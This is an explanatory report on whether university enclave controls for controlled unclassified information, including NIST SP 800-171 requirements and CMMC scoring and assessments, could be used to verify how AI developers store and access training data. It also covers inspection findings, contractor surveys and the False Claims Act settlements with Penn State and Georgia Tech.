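# Can University Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information Be Used to Verify How AI Developers Handle Sensitive Training Data?

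## Controlled unclassified information, research enclaves and AI training data

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a US law, regulation or government-wide policy requires its holders to safeguard or restrict. Common examples are export-controlled engineering data, law enforcement files and some personal and financial records. Universities hold CUI because they do research for federal agencies. They usually keep it in an enclave, a separate computing environment with its own boundary, accounts and logs. The data and all work on it must stay inside the enclave. These enclaves follow NIST SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology standard for protecting the confidentiality of CUI on systems outside the government.

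AI developers also hold sensitive data and train models on it. Outsiders learn how developers handle this data mainly from what the companies publish, and occasionally from a breach or lawsuit. University controls for controlled unclassified information (CUI) might help because they combine a written standard with some means of checking who meets it. Whether they would let an outsider verify how a developer stores and accesses training data depends on what CUI is, how an enclave works from day to day, and what an AI company keeps on its servers.

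### Who decides what is CUI

Until 2010, each federal agency had its own labels and rules for this kind of information. President Obama's Executive Order 13556, *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), called the result an "inefficient, confusing patchwork". Agencies marked documents inconsistently, restricted some more than necessary, and failed to share what they lawfully could. The order set up one programme for the whole executive branch, put the National Archives in charge of it and called for a public registry of categories. The detailed rules followed in the Code of Federal Regulations as 32 CFR Part 2002, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016).

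Under those rules the government decides what is CUI. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit controls on the information. The National Archives approves a category for that type of information and lists it in the registry. An agency then designates a particular document or dataset as part of the category, and whoever passes it on must label it first. Neither a university nor a company can make its own data CUI by judging them sensitive. The definition excludes information that an outside organisation keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or the organisation created or held it for one. So patient records that a hospital compiles for its own purposes are not CUI, but similar records that it collects for an agency can be.

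That exclusion keeps most AI training data out of the programme, however harmful a leak might be. Even when information qualifies, the regulation binds organisations outside the executive branch only through contracts, grants and other agreements.

In practice, what counts as CUI is less clear than the regulation suggests. Utah State University's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, a page of guidance for researchers, warns that agencies sometimes put CUI clauses into contracts that involve no CUI, and tells researchers to check with the sponsor. Two recent steps are meant to reduce this confusion. In a September notice, ISOO (2026), the office at the National Archives that runs the programme, told agencies to specify which of the information they supply to contractors is CUI, and how contractors can identify CUI in the information they produce themselves. A rule that the government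 proposed in June would go further. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026), the agency would fill in a standard form for each contract, naming the CUI involved. Both steps make someone other than the holder responsible for specifying which data need protection, whereas nobody outside the company has that responsibility for most of an AI developer's training data.

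Universities encounter CUI mostly in defence research and in some work for NASA. Suppose the Air Force wants an engineering professor to model how a new alloy behaves inside a jet engine, and supplies its own test measurements. The measurements are controlled technical information, a form of CUI that covers technical information with military or space applications. The university has to protect them because its contract with the Air Force requires it. Privately funded work on the same alloy would not be CUI, as Utah State points out, even if export-control law applied to it.

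NIST SP 800-171 already applies to some data that are not CUI. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) expects researchers who use its controlled-access data, such as human genomes, to meet the standard. An organisation that supplies data can therefore require the standard in its terms, even if the data are not designated as CUI.

### One researcher's path through an enclave

The professor with the alloy is invented, but the procedure comes from *CUI Projects at Pitt*, a University of Pittsburgh guide for faculty. Some details come from other universities that describe a step more fully.

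The university's contracts office finds the CUI clauses and will not sign the award until senior leadership has approved it and the research security office and the IT department have confirmed in writing that the professor has attended an intake meeting and agreed to the conditions. The professor then signs a technology control plan, which lists each team member, why each of them needs the data, the rooms they will work in and how the data will move. This plan covers only this project. A separate system security plan for the whole enclave defines its boundary and describes how the university meets each requirement of the standard.

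Every team member is screened against government lists of restricted parties, undergoes an identity check, takes several courses and signs rules of behaviour. Some sponsors admit only "US persons", broadly citizens and permanent residents. Review of the control plan alone can take several weeks and sometimes months, according to *Procedures for Regulated Data on HiPerGator-RV*, which describes the University of Florida's enclave. Utah State expects one seat in its enclave to cost about $2,500.

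Once the account is open, the professor logs in with a password and a second factor. The office computer acts as a terminal, displaying the work while the data stay in the enclave, which at Pittsburgh is a version of Microsoft's cloud for government work. The professor may not download the measurements, copy them to a USB stick or send them by ordinary email. Florida's machines generally have no internet access, and the university logs all activity on them. It also encrypts every file. According to the University of Florida's *HiPerGator-RV Security Overview*, system administrators cannot read a file unless someone has shared it with them, but the university keeps a copy of most users' keys, chiefly to comply with court orders. Keeping administrators out of the data therefore depends partly on the university's procedures for who may use those copies.

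At the University of California, Riverside, UCR Research Computing's *Secure Enclave Data Ingress & Decryption Protocol* (2026) allows only a person named in the data agreement to start transferring the measurements into the enclave. That person logs in through a gateway, connects to a closely monitored transfer machine and pulls the files directly from the agency's repository into encrypted storage. The files may never pass through a laptop. The agency gives the decryption passphrase by telephone to a designated security lead.

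Months later the professor wants to take a graph out of the enclave for a conference paper. CU Boulder's *The Preserve*, a description of the university's enclave, lists moving data out as something that requires an exception request. Under Colorado State University's *Secure Enclave M: and S: Drive Guidance*, users copy an outgoing file to a temporary drive, transfer it from there and then delete the copy. The contract also governs who may see the graph. Under DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a clause in the defence department's procurement rules, the university may not release unclassified information about the project to outsiders without written approval from the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. The request must identify the information, the medium and the purpose, and must arrive at least 10 business days before the planned release.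 The alloy project does not qualify for the clause's exemption for fundamental research, which applies only where the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project qualifies and no covered defence information is involved.

By now the records include a contract, a signed plan with a list of names, training certificates, login records, an export request and a letter of approval. An inspector could compare the names in the plan with those in the login records, or look for a file that left without a request. But the university produced all of these records itself, except the contract and the letter. Much of the routine checking is internal too. Under Purdue University's *Controlled Unclassified Information in Research (S-32)* (2025), the university's own security officer arranges the periodic audits, and its chief information security officer attests that the university complies.

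Some violations of the rules also leave no record. CU Boulder forbids users to share CUI on screen where unauthorised people can see it, but no log will show who was standing behind the user.

### What an AI developer holds

AI training data are sensitive if their disclosure, alteration or misuse could cause harm. Examples include health records, user conversations and dangerous biological data. A developer's obligations depend on how it obtained the data.

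Much training data comes from the public web, where automated programs copy pages in bulk, including personal details that people have posted or leaked. The developer usually has no agreement with the people concerned. Developers also license data from publishers, archives and companies with specialised records, and the licence may limit how they can use it. Chatbot users supply more data when they type in their symptoms, their legal troubles or their employer's code. Terms of service and privacy settings determine whether the developer may train on those conversations. Developers also buy data from vendors, who hire doctors, lawyers, programmers and others to write and grade examples. A vendor may keep a copy of this data, and the developer does not control the vendor's security. One such vendor, Mercor, has suffered a breach.

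Training data are generally not CUI, but data from government partners can be. If an agency supplies CUI to a developer under contract to build or adapt a model, the developer must follow the CUI rules for that data, like any other contractor. In a March notice, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering CUI into AI systems that connect to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control or to other environments that do not meet the standards for protecting it. The notice does not cover how developers store the web pages, licensed datasets and user inputs used to train their systems.

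Whatever route the data take, they change form on the way to a finished model, so a claim that "the training data are secure" can mean any of three things.

| Form | What it is | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | Pages, records and conversations as the developer collected them | The originals, often with names and dates |
| Processed training set | What remains after filtering, removal of duplicates and conversion into the numerical units a model reads | Most of the retained content, in a form that software can turn back into text |
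| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training | A working model, and perhaps some of the data |

Training repeatedly runs pieces of the processed set through the model and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. The finished weights contain no documents that an inspector could open, but anyone who has the weights can run the model and may be able to make it reproduce passages from the training data. Deleting a record from the raw corpus after training does not change the processed copy or the weights.

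The 2016 CUI regulation has no provision written for model weights. It treats re-use, meaning restating or incorporating controlled information in a new document, as a form of handling, and a processed training set fits that description fairly well. Weights are harder to classify. The regulation's definition of a document includes "other data compilations from which information can be obtained", so whether weights qualify depends heavily on how much of the original data someone can extract from a trained model.

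### Four questions to keep apart

People who ask whether an organisation protects its data properly may be asking different questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

- Is a control required?
- Is it in place?
- Can an outsider tell?
- Was the data lawfully obtained, and used as agreed?

For the alloy measurements, the contract shows whether a control is required. NIST SP 800-171 has 110 requirements in the revision that defence contracts use, and the contract makes them binding. According to UCR Research Computing's *UCR Data Security Plans (DSP) and High-Compliance Research*, the Riverside staff will not design an environment until they have read the data provider's agreement, because it determines the controls. A developer that collected its data by crawling the web may have no contract or agreement that sets the required controls.

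Whether a control is in place is a separate question from whether anyone requires it. A university may have switched off the complete logs it owes its sponsor, and a developer may keep excellent logs that no one requires. Whether an outsider can tell if a control is in place depends on who inspects it and what they are allowed to see. In April 2026, CU Boulder passed an assessment by an outside firm under CMMC, the Department of Defense's programme for checking contractors' security. Utah State certified itself at the same level a month later. The two enclaves may be equally secure, but an outsider has better evidence about Boulder's. In July the department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), suspended its plan to make such outside assessments a general requirement but left self-assessment in force.

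The fourth question differs from the others because an enclave controls only custody of the data. A developer could keep a library of pirated books behind flawless access controls, or train on conversations whose authors had refused permission, and the logs would show only that authorised staff had opened files in an authorised place. The CUI programme does have rules about use. Anyone who shares CUI must reasonably expect the recipient to have a lawful government purpose, and use that breaks the rules counts as misuse. But these rules are imposed by the regulation and the agreement, and the security standard adds nothing to them because it concerns confidentiality. The university template has seldom had to deal with lawful origin, because the sponsor typically supplies the data or pays for their creation, which leaves little doubt about where they came from. The origin of AI training data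 is often disputed.

### Two assumptions to test

Proposals to hold AI developers to the university model tend to assume that the developers' practices are weaker, which may be true. A fair test would compare an enclave with the most closely guarded data store at an AI company, rather than with everything the company does, because an enclave is a small restricted area inside a university that is otherwise quite open. EDUCAUSE's *NIST SP 800-171 Overview*, from an association for information technology in higher education, concedes that full compliance "does not align well" with open campus research, where groups share expensive instruments and graduate students come and go. Utah State opened its enclave only in May 2026, and CU Boulder counts itself among "just a handful" of universities with a certificate like its own.

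The other assumption is that sponsors trust universities more than AI developers. CU Boulder says its certificate shows sponsors that it is a trusted partner, but this is weak evidence because the university is advertising its own certificate. The government seems more guarded. It requires universities and other contractors to report on their own compliance, and it can pursue them under the False Claims Act, which makes those who submit false claims for federal money liable for damages. Mayer Brown notes that false certifications of compliance with the standard have often led to investigations and settlements under that law. If sponsors rely mainly on the contract and its penalties, a developer could in principle give them the same assurance by accepting the same terms. But copying a university's controls would not earn the same trust if sponsors rely on the university's public mission and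 its weaker incentive to neglect the rules.

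## What the rules require of a university enclave and how compliance is scored

DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in defence contracts, requires a university that holds CUI to follow the security controls in NIST SP 800-171 and to report breaches. CMMC checks that the university does so. At the level that applies to most CUI, it adds no security requirements of its own, according to the law firm McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*. An AI regulator could therefore borrow either the list of controls or the procedure for checking them without adopting both.

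Revision 2 of *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020) has 110 requirements in 14 families. Revision 3, published in NIST's *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (2024), reduced the total to 97 by merging or dropping requirements, and added families for planning, for acquiring systems and services, and for supply-chain risk. It also leaves some values for agencies to set, such as the number of days after which an organisation must disable an idle account. *Assessing CUI Security Requirements* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) rewrote the assessment procedures to match Revision 3.

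Neither of the 2024 documents binds defence contractors yet. The DFARS clause refers to whichever version is current when the government invites bids, but in May 2024 the department issued a deviation that held contractors to Revision 2. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024), the regulation at 32 CFR Part 170, also names Revision 2, so a newer edition will not apply to CMMC until the department amends the rule. The Department of War is still enforcing Revision 2 while it reviews the programme.

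### The controls on storage and access

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* (2024) lists all 110 requirements, most of them a single sentence long. Of these, 69 fall into the six families that most directly concern who can access the data and how the organisation stores it. CU Boulder's enclave, the Preserve, is a working example of several requirements.

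Access control is the largest family, with 22 requirements. The university must limit the system to authorised users, programs acting for those users and authorised devices. It must also limit what each user can do there, for example by letting someone read a file but not change it. Nobody should have more privileges than their job requires. The university must split duties so that one person cannot do serious harm alone. In practice, the administrator who grants access should not also manage the logs. The university must also control where CUI can travel, inside the system and out of it. The other requirements cover remote sessions, failed logins, unattended screens, wireless connections, phones, USB sticks and public websites.

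At CU Boulder, the lead researcher does much of this work, approving each person's access after confirming that they need it and meet the contract's criteria. The researcher also reviews the list of approved users periodically and tells the administrators when someone leaves or changes jobs. Users may connect only from a device that the university manages or owns, or that the sponsor has approved. Each research team has its own isolated sub-network, so access to the Preserve does not give a user access to every project.

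The 11 requirements on identification and authentication make the access rules enforceable. The system must establish who or what is connecting before it allows access. Administrators need a second factor, such as a code from a phone, however they log in, and ordinary users need one when they connect over a network. Most of the other requirements concern passwords and old accounts.

Nine requirements cover audit logs, and these matter most to anyone checking afterwards what happened to the data. The university must create and keep the records needed to investigate unauthorised activity, and must be able to trace each action to one person. It must also synchronise its clocks, raise an alert if logging fails, protect the logs from tampering and restrict who manages them. But the university decides which events to log and how long to keep the records. Under NIST commentary reproduced in the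 Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024), an organisation may build the capability to log every file access but turn it on only in specific circumstances, because it can slow the system down. In an example from the same guide, a company records the user, time and filename for every user action on systems that hold CUI. Both approaches could pass an assessment, but only the company in the example could later show who opened a particular file.

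Media protection covers the disks, tapes and paper that hold CUI. Its nine requirements include locking media up, labelling them, encrypting them for transport, protecting backup copies, and wiping or destroying media before disposal or reuse. Personnel security has only two requirements. The university must screen people before giving them access, and protect the system when they leave or transfer. The first requirement doesn't specify how thorough the screening must be, so a university could run a criminal background check or something lighter, unless the contract requires more.

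The last of these families, system and communications protection, has 16 requirements on the enclave's boundary and encryption. The university must monitor traffic at the boundary and block any it has not specifically allowed. A remote laptop must not connect to the enclave and the open internet at the same time. The university must protect CUI in storage and in transit, and any encryption it relies on to keep CUI confidential must use a product that has passed federal (FIPS) validation.

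These requirements do not prescribe a particular design. The Preserve runs in Microsoft's cloud services for government work, with virtual Windows desktops for users and graphics processors for those who need them. Michigan State University's *MSU achieves key research security milestone* (2026) describes another cloud enclave, which is fully isolated from the campus network. Purdue University's *Purdue obtains federal cybersecurity certification* describes a hybrid that connects the university's high-performance computers to a government cloud. Purdue's design is the most useful precedent for an AI developer because training a large model takes a computing cluster rather than a few virtual desktops. However, a frontier developer's clusters are far bigger than a university's.

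The remaining 41 requirements cover training, configuration management, incident response, maintenance, physical protection, risk assessment, security assessment, and protection against software flaws and malicious code. At Boulder, everyone who works with CUI takes a course before gaining access and again each year, according to CU Boulder's *Training & Compliance*. The university vets new software before it enters the Preserve, and project teams that manage their own machines there must log any changes they make to them. Under CU Boulder's *CMMC Requirements*, a project that needs Level 2 must use the Preserve to receive, store, create or send CUI.

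### Who does the checking, and which machines count

CMMC has three levels, and the contract determines which one applies.

| Level | Information covered | Security requirements | Assessment under the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unpublished information provided or produced under a federal contract | 15 basic ones | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | CUI | All 110 in NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 | Self-assessment or third-party assessor, every three years |
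| 3 | CUI in the department's most critical programmes | The 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | Government assessors every three years, after a third-party Level 2 certificate |

The Preserve's Level 2 certificate dates from before the July suspension and is valid for three years. NIST SP 800-172 is a supplement of stronger controls. The Department of Defense's slide deck *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards* describes Level 3 as aimed at "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who keep trying. Level 3 organisations must run a security operations centre around the clock, be able to send out a response team within 24 hours and test their defences by simulated attack at least once a year. A developer worried about theft by a foreign state would want to look at Level 3 first. A Level 2 certificate is not evidence that an enclave has any of those extra controls.

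At every level, the organisation must specify the scope of the assessment before the assessment begins. At Level 2, machines that store, process or transmit CUI must meet all 110 requirements. Firewalls, log servers and other security tools must meet the requirements relevant to what they do. For machines that could hold CUI but are barred from doing so by university policy, the assessor reads the system security plan and, if it documents them adequately, checks no further. If something looks wrong, the assessor may make a limited check, which must not materially add to the length or cost of the assessment. For laboratory test equipment that cannot be fully secured, the assessor only reads the plan.

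A machine is out of scope if it cannot hold CUI and does not protect machines that do. The regulation specifically exempts a computer that only displays a virtual desktop and passes on keystrokes and mouse movements. In the alloy example, the professor's office computer would be out of scope if the university had configured it that way.

A small boundary is legitimate, but it makes the assessor depend on the university's inventory. If a student has copied the alloy measurements to a departmental server, that server belongs in scope, but it will not be in the inventory and the assessor may never learn of it. An incomplete inventory would be a bigger problem at an AI developer, which copies a dataset repeatedly as it filters the text and converts it for training.

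An assessor cannot score an enclave that lacks an up-to-date system security plan, and must record that the assessment could not be completed. However, Ross and colleagues note on the standard's web page that the plan has no set format or level of detail. If the enclave uses a commercial cloud, the provider must meet either the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, or an equivalent. The university must also document which duties are its own and which are the provider's.

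### One requirement, taken through an assessment

NIST SP 800-171A, the companion to the standard, breaks the 110 requirements into 320 smaller statements that an assessor can find true or false, by the count in the security vendor Virtru's *You May Be Closer Than You Think*. These are the assessment objectives. Requirement 3.1.1, which limits access to authorised users, programs and devices, has six:

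- (a) The university has identified the authorised users.
- (b) It has identified the programs that act for them.
- (c) It has identified the devices that may connect.
- (d) Only authorised users can get in.
- (e) Only programs acting for authorised users can get in.
- (f) Only authorised devices can get in.

Assessors can examine documents and settings, interview staff, and test whether the system works as it should. At the alloy enclave, for example, an assessor might examine the access policy, the list of active accounts and their holders, the records of recent departures, and the list of approved devices. The assessor might then interview an administrator about how the university opens and closes accounts. To test the system, the assessor might watch the administrator open an account and ask someone to try connecting from an unapproved laptop.

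The laptop fails to connect, as it should. But a graduate student listed in the leavers' records left in May and still has an active account. The student is no longer an authorised user, so objective (d) is not met. One unmet objective fails the whole requirement, even if the other five are met.

Under the Department of Defense guide, an assessor should not rely on the administrator's account alone, because interviews show what staff believe and it takes a test to show what they have or have not done. The guide says most objectives are likely to need testing, but assessors need not use every method on every objective. They cannot count draft policies as evidence, but they decide how much evidence is enough, partly based on cost, so two competent assessors might stop at different points.

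The evidence stays with the university, which must keep it for six years. For a third-party assessment, the university must also compute a hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The assessor uploads the list of filenames and hashes to a government database. An investigator could recompute the hashes four years later to check whether the university had changed a log since the assessment, but not whether the log was accurate to begin with. For self-assessments, the regulation requires the university to keep the files but not to hash them.

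### Working out a score

The scoring rules are in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, which uses the same scale the department published in 2020, before CMMC took its present form. A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points and deducts points for each requirement the organisation does not meet. The deduction is five points if the failure could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, three if its effect is specific and confined, and one if its effect is limited or indirect. Two requirements allow partial credit, with a deduction of three points instead of five. The organisation gets partial credit on the first if it uses a second login factor only for remote and privileged users, and on the second if it encrypts CUI with a product that lacks federal validation.

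Under these weights, 42 requirements are worth five points, 14 are worth three and 51 are worth one. When the two requirements with partial credit are included, an organisation with a system security plan and nothing else would score minus 203.

Suppose the assessor of the alloy enclave finds the student's account and four other failures.

| Failure | Requirement | Points lost | Score left | Can the fix wait? |
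|---|---|---|---|---|
| A former student's account still works | 3.1.1 | 5 | 105 | No |
| Log entries do not identify the individual user | 3.3.2 | 3 | 102 | No |
| Only remote and privileged users need a second factor | 3.5.3 | 3 | 99 | No |
| The encryption lacks federal validation | 3.13.11 | 3 | 96 | Yes |
| Ordinary staff can edit stored logs | 3.3.8 | 1 | 95 | Yes |

An organisation that scores below the maximum of 110 can still get a conditional status, which makes it eligible for contracts, if it scores at least 88, or 80 per cent of the maximum. The alloy enclave scores 95 but does not qualify because of the requirements it has not met. Every unmet requirement must go into a plan of action, which lists the gaps and the dates for closing them. The regulation allows only one-point requirements in the plan, with an exception for encryption that is in use but not validated. Six requirements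 may not go in at all, including the system security plan and the logs of physical access.

So the university has to close the student's account, fix the log entries and extend the second factor to everyone. Its score then rises to 106, and it qualifies for conditional status. It has 180 days to validate the encryption and secure the logs, or the status expires. A third-party assessor must confirm the repairs if one did the original assessment. If the university assessed itself, it confirms the repairs itself.

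The weights reflect how much a failure would help an attacker, which suits the department's purposes but is less suitable for someone who wants to use the enclave's records as evidence. Protecting logs from tampering, separating duties and controlling where CUI flows are worth one point each. An enclave that failed only those three requirements would score 107 out of 110, and it could hold conditional status for 180 days while its staff were able to rewrite the record of who had opened what. An AI regulator that adopted the scoring would probably want to change these weights.

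An enclave can also get a perfect score despite known weaknesses. Under the regulation, a requirement counts as met if the system security plan documents a lasting exception, such as a medical device that cannot run modern security software, or if the organisation has a temporary fault and is making documented progress on the repair. Requirements that do not apply also count as met. Georgia Tech reports a perfect 110 for its enclave, Shield, after a third-party assessment. Shield may have no such exceptions, but readers could not tell from the score alone.

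### Between assessments

The government learns more from a third-party assessment than from a self-assessment. The third-party assessor uploads a finding for every objective, along with the name, date and version of the system security plan. A university that assesses itself reports only its overall score, the scope and the state of any plan of action. Others learn very little from either, because the certified professionals on an assessment team may not share their findings with anyone outside the assessment, except where the law requires it. A sponsor outside the Department of Defense, or a member of the public, must rely mostly on the university's own announcement.

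Because assessments are three years apart, a senior official must affirm after each one, and every year after that, that the organisation has implemented all the applicable requirements and will maintain them. A false affirmation may lead to liability under the False Claims Act. The department can also send its own assessors if it has reason to doubt a contractor's status, including after a report from anyone who knows how the organisation's security works. If the government's findings are worse than the existing result, they replace it, and the organisation cannot win further contracts that require that status until it obtains a new one.

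An earlier edition of the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* points out that the DFARS clause goes beyond NIST SP 800-171 in what it requires after a breach. The standard requires an organisation to track incidents and report them to the appropriate authorities, but sets no deadline. The clause requires a contractor to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. The contractor must also preserve images of the affected systems and the relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after the report, in case the department wants them. If the department asks, the contractor must give it access to any further information or equipment it needs for a forensic analysis.

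At Boulder these duties extend to individual researchers. Users must notify a dedicated address if they suspect an incident, and lead researchers must make their staff available to help contain it and capture evidence. For AI developers, the clause may be a more useful model than many of the technical controls, because it gives an outside body a contractual right to examine the contractor's machines. But only the department has this right, and it depends on the contractor noticing and reporting the incident.

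### What the standard leaves out

NIST derived the 110 requirements from the security controls that federal agencies apply to their own systems holding moderately sensitive information, where a loss would do serious but not catastrophic harm. It removed the controls that did not directly protect confidentiality. For example, it dropped most of the controls on planning for outages and kept only a requirement to keep backup copies confidential.

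Because the standard focuses on confidentiality, it has no requirement on the origin of data. The closest requirement covers labelling media, and the labels show that the contents are CUI and who may receive them. Revision 3 adds a family of requirements on supply-chain risk, which covers the suppliers of systems, components and services rather than the sources of a dataset.

The rules also require privacy notices for people who use the system. According to CSF Tools' *Access Control*, a web page that reproduces NIST's commentary, organisations can meet this requirement with a warning banner shown before login. It does not require them to notify the patients or chatbot users whose records are in the system, or to get their consent.

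These controls would also mostly miss data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in a training set to change how the model behaves. The system and information integrity family requires organisations to repair software flaws, scan files for malicious code and watch for attacks, but a poisoned example may be an ordinary paragraph of text with no malicious code in it. Access controls can limit who may alter a dataset once it is in the enclave, and good logs might identify who altered it, but neither helps if the text was already poisoned when the developer collected it. Level 3 also requires organisations to verify essential software by cryptographic signature or similar means, but this requirement does not cover the data.

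The controls on the flow of CUI do not determine what it may be used for either. According to NIST's commentary, they govern where information can travel "without explicit regard to subsequent accesses to that information". A training program authorised to read medical records could use them to build a commercial chatbot even if the patients had agreed only to a diagnostic tool.

NIST's full catalogue of controls for federal systems, SP 800-53, does cover some of this, including consent and the purposes for which an organisation may process personal information. A regulator could add these privacy controls to the university template for AI developers, but CMMC assessors do not check them, so the universities' certificates would provide no evidence of how well the controls work.

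## What inspections, surveys and court cases show about claimed compliance

The Department of Defense asks contractors to score their own security. Under the procurement clause *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations, the department has "Low" confidence in these scores because contractors generate them. Government inspections, surveys of contractors and two fraud cases against universities provide some evidence of whether that rating is fair.

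### What government inspectors found

The inspection most relevant to universities is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022). Its auditors examined how 10 academic and research contractors protected CUI. They tested selected controls they considered critical, rather than all 110 requirements, and excluded contracts for fundamental research. The contractors are anonymous, so readers cannot tell which are universities and which are companies.

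| What the auditors found | Contractors, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No automated limits on USB sticks and other removable media | 5 |
| No second login factor, or no enforcement of strong passwords | 4 |
| Accounts left open after long inactivity | 4 |
| Slow to find and fix vulnerabilities | 3 |
| Unencrypted workstation hard drives | 2 |
| Missing physical security controls | 2 |
| No monitoring of network traffic or scanning for viruses | 1 |
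| No incident response plan | 1 |

Most of these are basic failures. The open accounts resemble the former student's login in the alloy example. Ten contractors are too few to estimate a failure rate for research institutions generally, and the audit is older than the certificates that universities such as CU Boulder now hold. But all 10 were already required by contract to meet the standard.

The DoD OIG auditors blamed the department's contracting officers for not checking whether the contractors complied. A rule that took effect in November 2020 required such checks, but only for new contracts and extensions. When the auditors recommended assessing older contracts too, the department's pricing and contracting director objected that this would need new rules and negotiations. The auditors replied that contracting officers already had the authority. A research official in the same department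 disputed a different finding, arguing that one contractor had met the requirements on encryption and removable media. That contractor relied on physical security, which the auditors thought too weak against insiders.

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, says the department set up CMMC in response to a 2019 DoD OIG audit, which found that contractors had implemented CUI controls inconsistently. According to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), from the defence industry association NDIA, contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, and the Secretary of Defense asked for an investigation. The auditors selected 26 contractors, but only nine had contracts that they could evaluate. DoD OIG describes the 26 as a nonstatistical sample, so the results do not generalise to other contractors.

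The department also has a standing team of inspectors, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, in the Defense Contract Management Agency. Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, listed the 10 requirements that contractors most often failed in the center's assessments. The most common failure was using encryption without federal validation, followed by missing second login factors. Three of the 10 concerned audit logs: reviewing which events to log, raising an alert when logging fails, and analysing the records. Failing either of the first two of these log requirements deducts only one point, so a contractor can fail both and still report a high score.

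Jacob Hill of Summit Seven, a firm that sells compliance services, said in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* that contractors report a high score and inspectors then tell them they were "probably 100, 150 points less". Hill gave no data, so this gap should not be treated as a measured average. The 2022 audit cannot confirm it because the auditors counted failed controls and did not recalculate anyone's score.

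At least one documented gap is larger. The defence contractor MORSE Corp reported a score of 104 in January 2021, according to the Justice Department's account of its settlement with the company. In July 2022 a consultant hired by the company put the true score 246 points lower, at minus 142. MORSE Corp corrected the score only in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and later paid $4.6 million. Forensic Legibility's *Federal Contract Eligibility Granted on a Security Score*, an analysis on an anonymous website, counts this among seven cybersecurity settlements under the False Claims Act in 2025. Because prosecutors choose bad cases, this one is weak evidence of how wrong scores usually are.

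The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's third-party assessors, has to meet the same 110 requirements in its own enclave. In an August letter to the department, it admitted that its self-assessments had "lacked the necessary rigor", which became clear when it paid for a mock assessment and then faced government inspectors. It explained that IT staff who report a gap are reporting their own shortcomings to their bosses. The Cyber AB benefits when contractors have to hire assessors, which somewhat weakens its general argument about self-assessment, but its admission about itself is more persuasive because it was embarrassing to make.

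### Whether contractors believe their own scores

Two companies that sell security and compliance products have surveyed defence contractors about their scores. CyberSheath commissioned one of the surveys from Merrill Research, which questioned 302 contractors in May 2026. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that the average score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, the highest in five years. The share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94 per cent in 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025 and 65 per cent in 2026.

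An average of 51 is well below the 88 that a contractor needs for even a conditional CMMC status. This means many contractors are reporting that they do not comply, which counts against the idea that everyone inflates their score. The survey does not show why confidence fell. Contractors may have become careless, or the outside assessments due to start in November may have prompted them to check their systems more closely and find problems they had missed.

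Cybersecurity Dive reported that only 1 per cent of respondents considered themselves completely ready for a certification assessment, and a third considered themselves at least 80 per cent ready. CyberSheath has an interest in contractors feeling unready. Still, 90 per cent of respondents favoured a legal minimum standard, and 77 per cent thought that complying with the defence rules meaningfully improved national security.

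Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* describes another vendor's survey, in which 96 per cent of contractors were confident that their score would hold up under scrutiny, although far fewer had the evidence to support it. Much of the difference from CyberSheath's 65 per cent may come from the wording of the question, since a contractor can be "confident" without being "very confident". Neither company inspected respondents' systems to check their scores. The surveys therefore measure what contractors believe about their compliance, and most of those contractors are businesses rather than universities.

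### Penn State and Georgia Tech

The two university cases began with complaints from the universities' own staff. Matthew Decker had been chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory, which does defence research. He sued the university on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. In October 2024 Penn State agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle, and Decker received $250,000 of it.

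The Justice Department's announcement covers 15 contracts or subcontracts involving the Department of Defense or NASA between 2018 and 2023. It alleged that Penn State had not implemented some of the required controls, had not properly carried out plans to fix the gaps, and had used an outside cloud provider that did not meet the Department of Defense's security requirements. According to the government, Penn State's scores showed sponsors that controls were missing, but the university misrepresented the dates by which it would implement them.

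In the Georgia Tech case, the government alleged that the score itself was false. Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, former members of the university's cybersecurity team, brought the case, and the government joined it and filed its own complaint in August 2024. The complaint concerned the Astrolavos Lab, which did cyber-defence research for the Air Force and DARPA, the defence department's advanced research agency. The government alleged that the lab had no system security plan until at least February 2020 and did not run antivirus software on its computers until December 2021. According to the complaint, the professor in charge had resisted antivirus software for years, but accepted it within days when the university suspended the lab's invoices.

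In December 2020 Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for its whole campus. The government alleged that the score was false because the university had no campus-wide system to score, and that it described a "fictitious" environment that no one used for defence information. In September 2025 the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles the university's research contracts, paid $875,000 to settle. The two whistleblowers shared $201,250.

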